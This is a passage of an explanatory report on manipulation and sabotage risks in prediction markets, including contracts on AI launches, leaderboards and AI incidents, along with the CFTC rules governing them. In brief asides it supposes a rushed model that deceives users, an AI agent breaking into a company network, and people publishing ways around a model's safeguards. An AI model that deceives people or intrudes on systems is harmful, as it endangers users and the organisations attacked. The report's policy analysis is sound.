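The CFTC presumably chose a manipulation charge because nobody can misappropriate their own plans. Akin Gump notes that an aide who secretly bet on Santos's travel problems could have faced an insider trading charge instead. An AI lab that bet on its own release probably wouldn't be misappropriating anything either, because it owns the secret of its launch date. Insider trading law might therefore not apply, and the government would have to show that the lab had manipulated the market.

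### False prices often correct themselves

Santos manipulated the price. He sold both of his positions instead of waiting for the payout, so he needed other traders to believe his posts for only a few hours or days. Armstrong changed the outcome, so the contracts on his words paid $1 regardless of what other traders believed.

Economists have mostly not worried about price manipulation, because other traders can make money by undoing it. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory market in 2006 by giving some participants a reason to push the price up. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), the other participants expected biased orders and discounted them, and the price stayed about as accurate as before.

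*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to Kyle's model, in which an insider's orders mix with those of careless traders. The other traders allow for the direction in which the manipulator usually pushes, so the average push has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading works like extra careless betting. It makes knowing the truth more profitable, so more people do research, and the price can become more accurate than it would be without the manipulator.

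Election markets have given similar results. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) studied a trader who apparently wanted George W. Bush to look weak before the 2004 election. On 15 October, heavy selling on the exchange TradeSports cut the price of a Bush victory from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the attack ended, the fall was no longer statistically detectable. Rhode and Strumpf also studied New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly and newspapers often accused them of rigging the odds. Prices usually returned to about their earlier level within days, though the effects seem to have lasted longer in local races. During the 2000 campaign, one of the researchers made 11 planned investments in the Iowa Electronic Markets, worth $3,116 in total, choosing the side at random. Half of the effect on prices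 disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

The attack on Bush's price may still have achieved its aim. It cost about $20,000 and was covered in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Someone who wanted investors to think that a lab was about to pause its training could probably get similar coverage for much less, since a few hundred dollars can move the price in many AI markets, and news sites report those prices.

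A larger experiment found that small distortions can last. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to have their price pushed up five percentage points, pushed down five points, or left alone. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets corrected themselves better if they had more traders or if another site had a forecast of the same event. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a five-point push survives because the new price still looks plausible, unlike the price after a sudden crash to 10.

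Most AI contracts have few traders, so the Manifold experiment is probably a better guide to them than a presidential election market. Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when no one has manipulated the market. In experiments reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected manipulation made worse decisions because they ignored useful prices.

### Why control of the event is different

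The reassuring results all assume that the manipulator can't change the truth. Traders who bought Bush contracts at 10 cents did well because the attack hadn't changed his chance of winning.

Suppose instead that an executive buys No on a launch by 30 September, raising the price of No from 20 cents to 40. An analyst reads the lab's published code, correctly concludes that the model is ready, and sells No at 40 cents. The executive then postpones the launch, and the analyst loses 60 cents a contract. A more confident analyst would have sold more contracts and lost more money. The executive's trades made the price more accurate, so a check of its calibration wouldn't reveal the problem.

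Dai and colleagues found evidence of this on a large scale in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays according to whether Bitcoin's price rises or falls in that time. A trader who holds the contract can try to change the result by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the period ends. After the contract launched in February 2026, net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. Part of the price change then reversed within another ten seconds, which suggests that the orders didn't reflect real news.

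The researchers looked most closely at the tenth of periods with the most unusual late orders. When those orders were bets against a side that had at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. They attribute $8.2 million in profit over two months to 821 wallets, mostly at the expense of ordinary traders. They identified these wallets by their winnings, so some owners may have been lucky traders rather than manipulators.

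In August 2026, Polymarket switched to an average of the Bitcoin price, which soon covered the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push on the price then moved the result only a sixth as far, and the suspicious pattern largely disappeared. An AI contract that resolves from a leaderboard at noon on one day has a weakness similar to that of the old Bitcoin contracts. If it used the average ranking over a month, a late burst of votes would change the result much less.

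### How big a bet is too big?

Suppose a trader holds *q* contracts that each pay $1 and can do something that raises the chance of payment by *d*. Doing it costs the trader *c*, which includes effort, lost income and the risk of punishment. The expected payout rises by *q* × *d* dollars, so a trader who cares only about money gains by acting if

*q* × *d* > *c*

The price of the contracts doesn't matter at this point, because the trader has already paid it. Dividing both sides by *d* gives the largest position that leaves the trader no reason to interfere:

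*q* = *c* / *d*

If a delay would cost an employee $1,000 and raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the position limit is 5,000 contracts. For an executive who only has to say a word on a call, acting would cost almost nothing and raise the chance of winning by almost 100 percentage points, so practically any position is too large.

Kalshi bars anyone with influence over an outcome from betting on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Akin Gump reports that Kalshi used this rule to fine and suspend two candidates, one in California and one in Virginia, for trading contracts on their own candidacies. Read literally, such a rule would stop anyone who votes on Chatbot Arena from betting on its rankings.

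An exchange could instead limit everyone's position without knowing who has influence. But the limit would have to be low enough to deter the person with the smallest *c*/*d*, and it would fail if that person used several wallets or asked friends to bet. Macey and Enriques call contracts that a trader can materially influence "corruption-prone" and would generally keep them off exchanges.

### Employees who bet on their own project

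In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) modeled employees who can bet on whether their own project will meet its deadline. The employees disagree about its chances, so optimists buy Yes and pessimists buy No. Each can then work to help or hinder the project, which multiplies or divides its odds of success. Each extra bit of effort is harder than the last.

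Everyone pushes the outcome toward the side they have bet on. Much of this effort is wasted because the two sides cancel each other out, though usually not exactly.

In the model, a contract trades at 25 cents between two equally risk-averse employees, one of whom puts the chance of success at 50% and the other at 10%. If a certain amount of effort can multiply or divide the odds by 1.5, the optimist expects it to raise the chance from 50% to 60%, while the pessimist expects it to lower the chance only from 10% to about 7%. They hold opposite sides of the same contracts, so the optimist has more to gain and puts in more effort.

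The project therefore becomes more likely to succeed than it would have been without the market. When the price is above 50 cents, the pessimist pushes harder and success becomes less likely. The betting moves the chance of success toward 50%, but not past it.

The model assumes that helping and hindering take the same effort, which seems wrong for an AI launch. Many people have to finish their work for a launch to happen on time, but one person may be able to delay it by reporting a problem. Real bets would therefore probably cause more delays than the model implies.

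### What it would take at a lab

The documented cases above come from outside AI, so these examples use invented figures for pay, influence and risk. A contract pays out if a lab releases a model by 30 September. Yes costs 80 cents and No costs 20 cents.

For example, an engineer might earn $300,000 a year and have $1 million in shares that the lab could take back. Insisting on another week of tests would raise the chance of missing the deadline from 20% to 70%. It would also add two percentage points to the chance that the lab discovers the engineer's bet, which would cost the engineer the shares and a year's salary. The expected cost is 2% of $1.3 million, or $26,000. A contractor with the same influence earns $60,000 a year and has no shares, so the expected cost is only $1,200.

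The executive who sets the date can guarantee the delay. A week's delay would reduce the value of the executive's $50 million in shares by 0.1%, or $50,000. A two-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing all the shares would add $1 million to the expected loss.

A team of five has bet on a different contract, which costs 40 cents and pays if the lab's model leads a leaderboard. By tuning the model to please voters, they can raise its chance of leading from 40% to 55%. This takes a weekend of work, worth $2,000 to each of them, and adds no suspicion because improving the model's ranking is their job.

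| Who bets | Rise in chance of winning | Cost of acting | Largest safe position | Price of that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50 points | $26,000 | 52,000 contracts | $10,400 |
| Contractor | 50 points | $1,200 | 2,400 contracts | $480 |
| Executive | 80 points | $1,050,000 | 1,312,500 contracts | $262,500 |
| Leaderboard team | 15 points | $10,000 | About 67,000 contracts | About $26,700 |

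The executive has the most control but would need a bet far larger than current release contracts could absorb. The engineer would also struggle to buy 52,000 contracts without moving the price. The contractor needs to bet barely more than $480, which is possible even in a fairly thin market. The team could probably place its bet too, since leaderboard contracts are the most heavily traded AI contracts.

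An exchange could deter the contractor by limiting everyone to 2,400 contracts. But then an analyst who found a price wrong by ten points could expect to make only $240, which is little reward for careful research.

Longer periods would help more, because a short delay would change the answer less often. If launches are equally likely on any day, someone who could delay a launch by a week could push it past the end of a month about 23% of the time, but past the end of a quarter only about 8% of the time.

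People who own shares in the lab have a reason to change a launch date even without a bet. If releasing the model on time raised the lab's value by 1%, the executive would gain $500,000 and the engineer $10,000. The contractor would gain nothing, so a prediction market changes the contractor's incentives the most. The leaderboard team already has a professional reason to please voters, and a bet would strengthen that reason.

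Outsiders can also try to influence a leaderboard. Castle warns in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target?* that a trader with no connection to an AI company could profit by using bots to inflate its model's metrics. Blind voting makes this harder on Chatbot Arena, because a bot would first have to work out which model wrote which answer.

### Delaying a launch and rushing one

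It would be hard to prove that someone had delayed a release to win a bet. Macey and Enriques compare such bets with the case of two Major League Baseball pitchers, whom prosecutors charged in November 2025 with rigging individual pitches for bettors. Pitchers often throw bad pitches, so a rigged one looks normal, as would a request for another week of safety tests. Even if investigators found the bet, they would still have to show that the safety concern was insincere. Honest testers might then hesitate to ask for more time, in case colleagues accused them of betting on the deadline.

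Someone who has bet on Yes has a reason to rush the launch, perhaps by skipping a test or approving a borderline result. One person usually can't speed up a launch that depends on many others. But when the launch is waiting on only one approval, the person who gives it can have as much influence as anyone who could cause a delay.

An unnecessary delay makes users wait a few more days for the new model, but a premature launch could give millions of people a model that deceives them or helps attackers. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests. A tester holding 10,000 Yes contracts on that release would have had thousands of dollars at stake in the test results. The cost *c* in the formula includes only what the tester stands to lose, so a limit that makes interference unprofitable on average may still be too high when the public would bear most of the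 harm.

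## The Pentagon's cancelled market and bets on harmful events

In July 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned prediction market on the Middle East, a day after two senators accused it of inviting people to bet on terrorism. One of the critics' main worries was that somebody might cause a disaster to win a bet on it. That worry applies just as much to contracts on AI accidents.

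### What DARPA paid for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began funding work on prediction markets in 2001. Robin Hanson helped design the Policy Analysis Market at Net Exchange, one of the firms that won a grant, as he recounts in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. The team planned to have traders forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement for each of eight nations in each quarter of the year. Traders would also forecast some totals, including world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. The plan came to about a hundred basic markets.

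The designers cared most about combinations of these. For example, a trader could bet on how stable Saudi Arabia would be if US troops left, and on how that would affect its neighbors and oil prices. In the first trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then tried an automated market maker, as Ford and Firm X later did. In laboratory tests, six traders using it set 255 prices in five minutes, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events.

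The team had budgeted $50,000 for the market maker's losses, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. Trading was to start on 1 September 2003 with 100 testers, who would get $100 each, and to open to the public in January.

Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, built a website to attract traders. In the faint background of a sample screen, he put examples of "miscellaneous" contracts, including ones on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. Another was on the overthrow of the king of Jordan, priced at 23 cents, according to the Congressional Record's *Trading in Death* (2003).

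Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan showed the screen to reporters on 28 July, and the defense secretary cancelled the whole research program the next morning. Hanson writes that nobody in Congress asked in between whether the accusations were true or whether the team could drop the offending contracts. DARPA said nothing in its own defense. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told senators he shared their shock but also praised the agency as "brilliantly imaginative in places where we want them to be imaginative", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*.

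The market was in trouble before anyone noticed the screen, because the Senate had already voted against funding the office it belonged to. John Poindexter ran that office, and his plan for mass electronic surveillance had led to the vote. In August, the exchange TradeSports let people bet on whether Poindexter would keep his job until the end of the month, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003).

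### Did small stakes answer the critics?

The transcript *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003) records Wyden asking why terrorists wouldn't bet on their own attacks, either to raise money or to mislead the authorities about their plans. The market's website promised that DARPA would not know who the traders were. Wyden also said that anyone with inside information about an attack should call the FBI instead of buying contracts. Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel about an American betting market on his overthrow. Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader, told the Senate that "most traders try to influence their investments".

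Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people could have bet on individual attacks. His objection seems fair for the hundred basic markets, which covered totals and trends, but it is less convincing for the miscellaneous contracts, because the team's own examples of these were an assassination and a missile attack.

The limit on bets is a better reply. Someone who spent $30 on the Arafat contract at 23 cents would have bought about 130 contracts and made a profit of $100 if he was killed, which is too little to motivate an assassination. A terrorist group could have opened many accounts, but its winnings would still have been limited to what the market maker could lose plus the other traders' small deposits.

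Small stakes do less to prevent deception. In *Terrorism: There's No Futures in It*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz (2003) warned that anonymous traders could manipulate a market with few participants, creating "a false sense of security" or a false alarm. He argued that if traders had to give their names, people who knew about terrorism would be reluctant to trade. Sending a false signal would have been cheap in a market where $30 was a large bet, but other traders who noticed it could have corrected it just as cheaply.

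Stiglitz also asked why anyone would expect the selected traders to know about terrorist plots, and whether the government shouldn't investigate any who did. But the market didn't depend on such knowledge, since an expert on the Saudi army or the oil trade could have contributed a great deal without it. And because bets were limited, someone who did know about a plot would have given up only about $100 by calling the FBI instead of betting. The limit weakened Wyden's objection too, but it also meant that the market could pay very little for a secret.

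Hanson later argued that even markets on specific features of terrorist attacks might have some value. *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005), a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, summarizes his argument and adds that such markets would be worth much less than markets on questions such as how a change in the Homeland Security budget would affect the harm from terrorism. The government may have lost forecasts of this second kind when it cancelled the program, but nobody knows whether the market would have worked, because the team never tested it outside the laboratory.

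These replies would not have satisfied people who found betting on deaths repugnant however small the stakes. Insurers also price deaths, but they do it to compensate families, and trading on the total number of casualties doesn't serve that purpose.

### Do people cause disasters to make money?

At least one person has tried to profit from a bet by causing harm. On 11 April 2017, three bombs exploded beside the bus taking the German football club Borussia Dortmund to a Champions League match, injuring a player, Marc Bartra, and a police officer. Letters at the scene blamed Islamists, but ten days later police arrested a 28-year-old man who had stayed at the team's hotel and bought put options on the club's shares, partly with borrowed money. A put option gains value when the share price falls. Prosecutors said he had hoped that several players would die and that he would profit when the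 shares collapsed. He admitted the bombing but denied meaning to kill anyone. A court in Dortmund convicted him of attempted murder in November 2018 and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

The evidence from the attacks of 11 September 2001 points the other way. Purchases of put options on the parent company of United Airlines surged on 6 September, and purchases of those on American Airlines' parent surged on 10 September. Hijackers crashed two planes from each airline, and many people concluded that someone with advance knowledge had bet on the attacks. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, reported in 2004 that a single American institutional investor with no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of the United options. As part of the same strategy, that investor had also bought 115,000 shares in American, which would have made little sense if it expected the attacks. Much of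 the trading in American's options came from subscribers to a newsletter that had recommended the trade on 9 September.

Not everyone accepted this. The economist Allen Poteshman compared the option purchases with those in earlier periods and concluded in 2006 that they were unusual enough to be consistent with foreknowledge. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Poteshman measured how rare the trading was, while investigators could ask who had traded and why. Like Poteshman, analysts who flag suspicious wallets on Polymarket can measure how unusual the trading is but can't question the traders.

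The Dortmund attack shows that somebody will try to kill for a trading profit, and 9/11 suggests that even people about to cause a disaster may not bet on it. Terrorists with political aims may not care about the money, or may fear that a large trade would expose them. But two cases cannot show how often people cause harm for profit. Investigators may have missed attackers who bet modestly and disguised an attack as an accident. Still, stock markets have let people profit from plane crashes and factory fires for generations, and proven cases of traders causing them are very rare.

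An event contract pays out if the event happens, regardless of how share prices respond. The Dortmund bomber bet that the club's shares would fall after his attack, but they barely did. A contract on "an explosion near the team bus" would have paid him in full. An event contract might also be the most direct bet available on an accident at a lab without publicly traded shares.

Macey and Enriques compare bets on harmful events to buying life insurance on a stranger. Britain made such policies void in 1774, and US courts objected that they gave the buyer an interest in the stranger's early death. A policy is valid only if the buyer would suffer a real loss from the death. By analogy, a hospital that bought a contract on a cyberattack would be insuring itself, whereas most people on Polymarket would have nothing to lose from the attack. Macey and Enriques single out "sabotage-payoff contracts",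 such as bets on a website outage or a blackout, because employees and sometimes outsiders can cause the event.

They would ban a bet on a biological attack on Israel but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran. That line is hard to draw, because a leader can lose power by being killed. In 2026, Ali Khamenei was killed while Polymarket and Kalshi both had contracts on whether he would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. Polymarket paid out in full, while Kalshi settled at the last price before his death so that nobody would profit directly from it. The economist Rajiv Sethi points out in *Trading on Violence* that a killer could still profit by buying early and letting the price rise before the attack. For example, a killer who bought at 10 cents would gain 30 cents a contract if the last price were 40 cents, compared with 90 cents if the contract paid out in full.

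The same problem affects some AI contracts that seem harmless. A contract on whether a lab's chief executive will leave by December also pays out if someone kills the executive, unless its rules exclude death.

### Paying forecasters without rewarding sabotage

A company or government that wants forecasts of accidents could try to design payments that nobody can increase by causing an accident. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worked out when this is possible and what it costs. They call a payment scheme "principal-aligned" if a forecaster never gains by making things worse for the principal, who pays for the forecast.

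An ordinary scheme fails this test. Suppose a lab asks a member of staff for the probability of an accident, *q*, and pays a dollar minus the squared error used in the Brier score:

payment = $1 − (*outcome* − *q*)²

Forecasters expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. If the true chance of an accident is 10%, an honest forecaster expects to earn 91 cents. But a forecaster who reports 100% and then causes the accident gets the full dollar. The nine-cent gain from sabotage won't tempt anyone, but it would be $90,000 if the lab multiplied the payments by a million.

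The lab can remove this incentive by adding a fixed bonus, *b*, if there is no accident. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so it gives nobody a reason to understate the risk. If the true chance of an accident is *p*, an honest forecaster now expects

1 − *p* + *p*² + *b*(1 − *p*)

The lab wants the forecaster's expected payment to fall whenever the risk, *p*, rises. The slope of that payment is 2*p* − 1 − *b*, where *b* is the bonus in dollars, so it is never positive if *b* is at least 1. With a $1 bonus, the honest forecaster in the example expects $1.81, while the saboteur still gets $1.

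The lab can afford the bonus for one forecaster, but if 200 people could cause the accident, it has to offer the bonus to all 200. An ordinary market scheme pays each new forecaster only for improving on the last estimate, so the lab pays for accuracy roughly once, no matter how many people take part. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any scheme for *n* forecasters that never rewards undesirable actions costs on the order of *n* times as much as one that ignores the problem. They found a similar cost when they limited what the forecasters could do, and when they allowed for uncertainty about what whoever is paying for the forecasts wants.

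A lab can bear some of that cost, and partly does already, because employees who own its shares lose money after a serious accident. But a public exchange can't pay every hacker not to attack. If it tried, each hacker could open many accounts and collect a bonus for each one.

Another difficulty with AI accidents is that the bonus has to depend on something the lab can observe, such as whether anyone has reported an accident. The bonus then rewards staff for keeping quiet as well as for being careful. To avoid that, the lab would need to look for accidents without relying on the staff who receive the bonus.

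Forecasters may also want to influence what a regulator does with the forecast. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, studied experts who care about the resulting decision and may lie to change it. Imagine a regulator that delays an AI model's launch for longer if the experts' average estimate of the risk is higher. Some experts own shares in the lab and some work for its rivals. Leaving out constants, the smallest distortion of the decision that any payment scheme can guarantee is about

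(γ / β) × (ℓ² / *n*)

where γ is the size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ measures how strongly the decision responds to their average, and *n* is the number of experts. A regulator that reacts twice as strongly to the forecast gets four times the distortion. Asking more experts helps, as long as their combined outside interests don't grow as well. A larger group is therefore better protected against lies but, by Shi and colleagues' result, more expensive to protect against sabotage.

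### Three contracts on AI accidents

The people who could interfere with a safety contract depend heavily on its wording. The table compares three hypothetical versions.

| Who might interfere | "A model causes a serious cyberattack by June" | "A lab reports an incident by June" | "The number of incidents in an official database this year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Carry out the attack or bring it forward | Cause an incident, though the lab must still report it | Add one incident among hundreds |
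| The lab's staff | Weaken a safeguard, or hide logs that link the attack to the model | Delay, bury or speed up the report | Report one large incident or several small ones |
| People who publish ways to misuse a model | Make an attack easier without attacking anyone | Push the lab into a public admission | Set off dozens of incidents at once |
| Officials who run the database | No role | No role | Decide what counts and when to enter it |

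The first contract is the most dangerous. A criminal gang already preparing an attack could buy 20,000 Yes contracts at 10 cents, if it found enough sellers, and make $18,000. That is probably less than it hopes to get in ransom, so the bet may not create a new attack. But it could lead the gang to strike in June instead of July, before the victim has repaired its systems. The contract would also need to define "serious", for example as damage above $100 million or the closure of a hospital, so an attacker would know exactly how much harm was needed to win the bet.

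People who publish ways to misuse a model are harder to deal with because publication can be useful. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards might publish it so that the lab fixes the flaw. Someone who had bought Yes could publish the same instructions without warning the lab, then wait for strangers to use them. Something similar happened with shares in 2016. The security company MedSec took flaws it had found in St. Jude Medical's heart devices to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares and then announced the flaws. Regulators later confirmed that the devices had vulnerabilities, but patients heard about the danger before the manufacturer had a fix.

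In return for these risks, a regulator would get only a price, and couldn't tell from a rise from 10 to 20 cents which model or which victim to worry about. An insurer needs to know how often attacks happen and how much they cost, and would learn little about either from a single yes-or-no contract. The insurer could buy Yes to offset future claims, but a market as small as Kalshi's contract on training pauses, which had about $27,000 in total trading, wouldn't cover the claims from one hospital.

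The second contract gives outsiders less reason to attack, since they can't be sure that the lab will report what they do. Its main weakness is that it pays people who bet on No if the lab stays silent. An engineer who holds No contracts and notices something odd in June only has to put off mentioning it, which takes almost no effort and looks the same as being busy. An employee who holds Yes contracts has a better incentive, to get real incidents reported promptly, but also has a reason to exaggerate trivial ones. A legal duty to report doesn't remove the problem. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, generally gave large AI developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, so a lab that discovered one on 20 June could lawfully wait until July.

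The price would also be hard to interpret, because

chance of a report = chance of an incident × chance that the lab reports it

Suppose one lab has a 10% chance of an incident and would report it 90% of the time, while another has a 45% chance and would report it only 20% of the time. Both contracts should trade at 9 cents. A regulator comparing the prices would think the labs equally safe, and if the second lab became more honest, its price would rise. Insurers would learn a little more, since claims often follow once an incident becomes public, but they could not tell a careful customer from a secretive one.

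The third contract resembles the contracts on totals that the Pentagon's designers had planned. Suppose traders expect about 400 incidents in the database this year, give or take 80, and a contract pays $1 if there are more than 400. One extra incident early in the year raises the chance of a payout by about half a percentage point. That is worth $50 to someone holding 10,000 contracts, which is little incentive to attack anyone. Forty false reports would raise the chance by about 19 points and be worth $1,900, so the database would need staff to check submissions.

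If the count stood at exactly 400 on 30 December, one of those staff could decide the whole contract by choosing whether to process another report from the backlog. A contract that paid a tenth of a cent per incident, instead of $1 above a threshold, would largely avoid this. The last entry would then be worth only $10 to someone with 10,000 contracts, and the 40 false reports only $400. This would not be an event contract in the usual sense, since the payment would vary. The exchange would still need to bar the staff from trading. It could also wait several months before settling, so that late reports counted toward the year in which the incident happened.

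Somebody who publishes a new way to misuse a popular model remains a threat, because thousands of users might try it and add many real incidents to the count. The database could limit the effect by grouping all incidents involving the same flaw into one entry, but its count would then be a worse measure of how many people were harmed.

A regulator could use such a forecast to decide how many investigators to hire, and an insurer could use it to judge whether claims are likely to rise. Both would have to watch for changes in reporting, since a new law requiring hospitals to report AI errors might double the count even if the number of errors stayed the same. They would also learn little about the worst accidents, because a chatbot that gives somebody the wrong dose and a model that shuts down a power grid could each count as one incident. Separate totals for minor and serious incidents would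 help, but there would probably be only a few serious ones each year, so a single attack could again decide who won.

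## Which AI contracts the rules allow, and proposals to change them

Registered US exchanges may open contracts on almost any AI launch, leaderboard or company decision, but probably not on a cyberattack. On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a rule on which event contracts it can prohibit. The rule concerns violence, crime and games, and it does little about lab employees who know or control the outcome of a bet. Exchanges mostly have to deal with those employees themselves, and several legal scholars want to change that.

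### What the December rule covers

The Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract as contrary to the public interest only if the contract involves one of these activities:

- anything illegal under federal or state law;
- terrorism;
- assassination;
- war;
- gaming;
- a similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule.

A CFTC regulation from 2011 seemed to ban contracts on the first five automatically. The CFTC's June proposal cites comments from eight senators, who wanted a complete ban on contracts about elections, war, terrorism and sport, and from the trading firm Susquehanna, which wanted the agency to judge contracts case by case. The CFTC sided with Susquehanna. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *CFTC comment on rulemaking* (2026) that election and geopolitical bets are also against the public interest. It pointed out that officials with inside information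 can easily abuse contracts on war and terrorism. Lab employees could similarly abuse contracts on launch dates, but the Act doesn't list product launches.

According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the final rule keeps the June proposal's case-by-case review and its definition of "involve". It takes effect 60 days after official publication, in February 2027 at the earliest. In the June proposal, the CFTC explained in detail how it meant to apply the review and the definition, though the final wording may differ in places.

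Under the definition, a contract involves an activity only if something that happens within that activity settles the contract. In the CFTC's example, a contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but a contract on how much oil passes through the strait doesn't, even though a war would change that amount.

### Where AI contracts fall

The table applies the June definitions to AI. The attack on the power grid is the CFTC's own example, and the other answers are inferences from how the CFTC treats similar contracts.

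| Contract | Does it involve a listed activity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lab releases a model by June | No | Releasing a product is legal |
| A lab pauses its training | No | So is pausing work on one |
| A lab's model leads a leaderboard based on users' votes | Probably not | It resembles an award, which the CFTC doesn't count as gaming |
| A lab's model wins an exhibition chess tournament | Probably | Chess is a game, and the tournament is entertainment |
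| A politically motivated cyberattack shuts down New York's electricity transmission for over 24 hours | Yes | The CFTC calls this terrorism |
| A criminal gang uses a model to attack a US hospital | Yes | The attack is a crime |
| A lab confirms that someone has stolen its model's weights | Probably not | The theft is a crime, but confirming it is legal |

The last answer follows from how the CFTC treats fraud trials. In its view, a contract on whether someone will be convicted of fraud doesn't involve illegal activity, because a court's judgment settles the contract. An exchange could therefore avoid the rule by asking whether a lab will confirm a crime instead of whether the crime will happen.

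The CFTC has tried to close one such loophole by treating a contract as involving terrorism, war or assassination if any of these could bring about the event, unless the terms exclude it. For example, a contract on whether a foreign leader leaves office involves assassination, but the exchange can avoid this by counting only electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure or natural death. An exchange should also exclude killings from a contract on whether a lab's chief executive leaves, although it is less clear that this part of the rule would cover an executive in San Francisco, because the CFTC generally uses "assassination" for killings outside the United States.

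A contract on whether a lab will report a serious incident is harder to classify, because the incident could be a terrorist attack. The CFTC's closest example is a contract on new airport security screening, which falls outside the rule, presumably because the government still has to decide on the screening, whatever prompted it. A lab also has to decide to report an incident, so a contract on the report would probably fall outside the rule too.

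Whether the rules allow contracts on accidents is uncertain for another reason. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network and nobody intended it to, there may be no crime. But a hostile government could use the same agent for an attack. An exchange listing a contract on accidents would therefore have to exclude attacks, and someone would have to determine which had occurred before paying anyone.

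### The right questions about the wrong contracts

If a contract involves a listed activity, the CFTC weighs the contract's benefits against its harms. It considers whether the price would help people make economic decisions, or whether people could use the contract to protect themselves against losses. Against those benefits, it considers whether the contract would be easy to manipulate, have unclear terms, or encourage people to leak or misuse confidential information, and whether the exchange can police the trading. For terrorism, assassination and war, it also considers the danger to national security and the risk that someone will commit violence to win a bet. No single factor is decisive, but the CFTC considers contracts on these three subjects "highly likely" to fail this test. It takes the same view of contracts on federal crimes, except those on general crime rates over long periods.

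An exchange can improve a contract's chances of being allowed by banning likely insiders and checking its customers' identities. A contract is also more likely to be allowed if prohibiting it would push traders to less regulated foreign sites. Awkwardly, this means that the more people want to bet on something harmful, the stronger the case for letting them do it in the United States.

Banning insiders can leave a market with no informed traders. The CFTC counts it against a contract if the only people with any insight into the event may not trade. Its examples are the location of a military attack and referees' calls in a game. Kalshi's contract on training pauses, which the labs' staff may not trade, has much the same weakness. But the CFTC can't prohibit it on that ground, because pausing training isn't a listed activity.

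The CFTC's reasoning about sports contracts would also work fairly well for AI contracts. The agency is comfortable with bets on final scores and season-long statistics, because many players contribute and a player who cheats is likely to stand out. It is wary of bets that depend on one referee's decision or one discrete action. A contract on the number of models all labs release in a year is more like a bet on a season's statistics, while a contract on one lab's launch date is more like a bet on a referee's call. The CFTC has focused on sport because sports contracts attract so much money. Gayed reports that they drew about $6 billion from 1.55 million accounts in December 2025 alone.

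### What "readily susceptible to manipulation" means for a launch

For an ordinary launch contract, the main remaining restriction on listing is the general rule that exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The exchange normally certifies this itself and can open the contract the next business day. Insiders who bet on the contract can violate the antifraud rules, but those rules don't stop the exchange from listing it.

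Whether a launch contract meets the standard depends on what "readily" means. An exchange could argue that many people work on a launch, that executives would lose far more from a delay than they could win, and that it has banned the lab's staff from trading. A critic could reply that one person may be able to delay a launch by asking for another week of tests. In the earlier invented example, a contractor with that power had a reason to use it after spending just over $480 on No contracts. Many monthly launch contracts would fail if the standard means that nobody with influence can buy a big enough position to make interference worthwhile, but nearly all would pass if it means only that interference is difficult for most traders.

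The Act defines which events fall under the CFTC's public-interest power, and one part of that definition requires the event to be "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. If an executive bets on a launch that the executive can delay, the event arguably doesn't meet that condition. The contract might then fall outside the CFTC's power, even though the executive's control is the best reason to use it.

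The CFTC may not yet have written the most important rule for AI contracts. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the agency may write further rules on the general requirements for exchanges, including the one on manipulation. Those rules could specify how many people must share control of an event, or how long a period a contract must cover, before an exchange may certify the contract.

A contract that the CFTC can prohibit may still pay out before the agency decides whether to prohibit it. Under the CFTC's June proposal, the agency has to start a review within ten days of listing and then has 90 days to decide. It can ask the exchange to suspend trading in the meantime, but can't require it. A contract on whether a cyberattack will happen by the end of the month would therefore pay out long before the CFTC had to decide. The agency can issue one order for a whole group of similar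 contracts, which should discourage exchanges from listing a new one every month. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* says the CFTC expects its clearer rules to shorten reviews and reduce disputes about what the rules cover.

### Finding out who is betting

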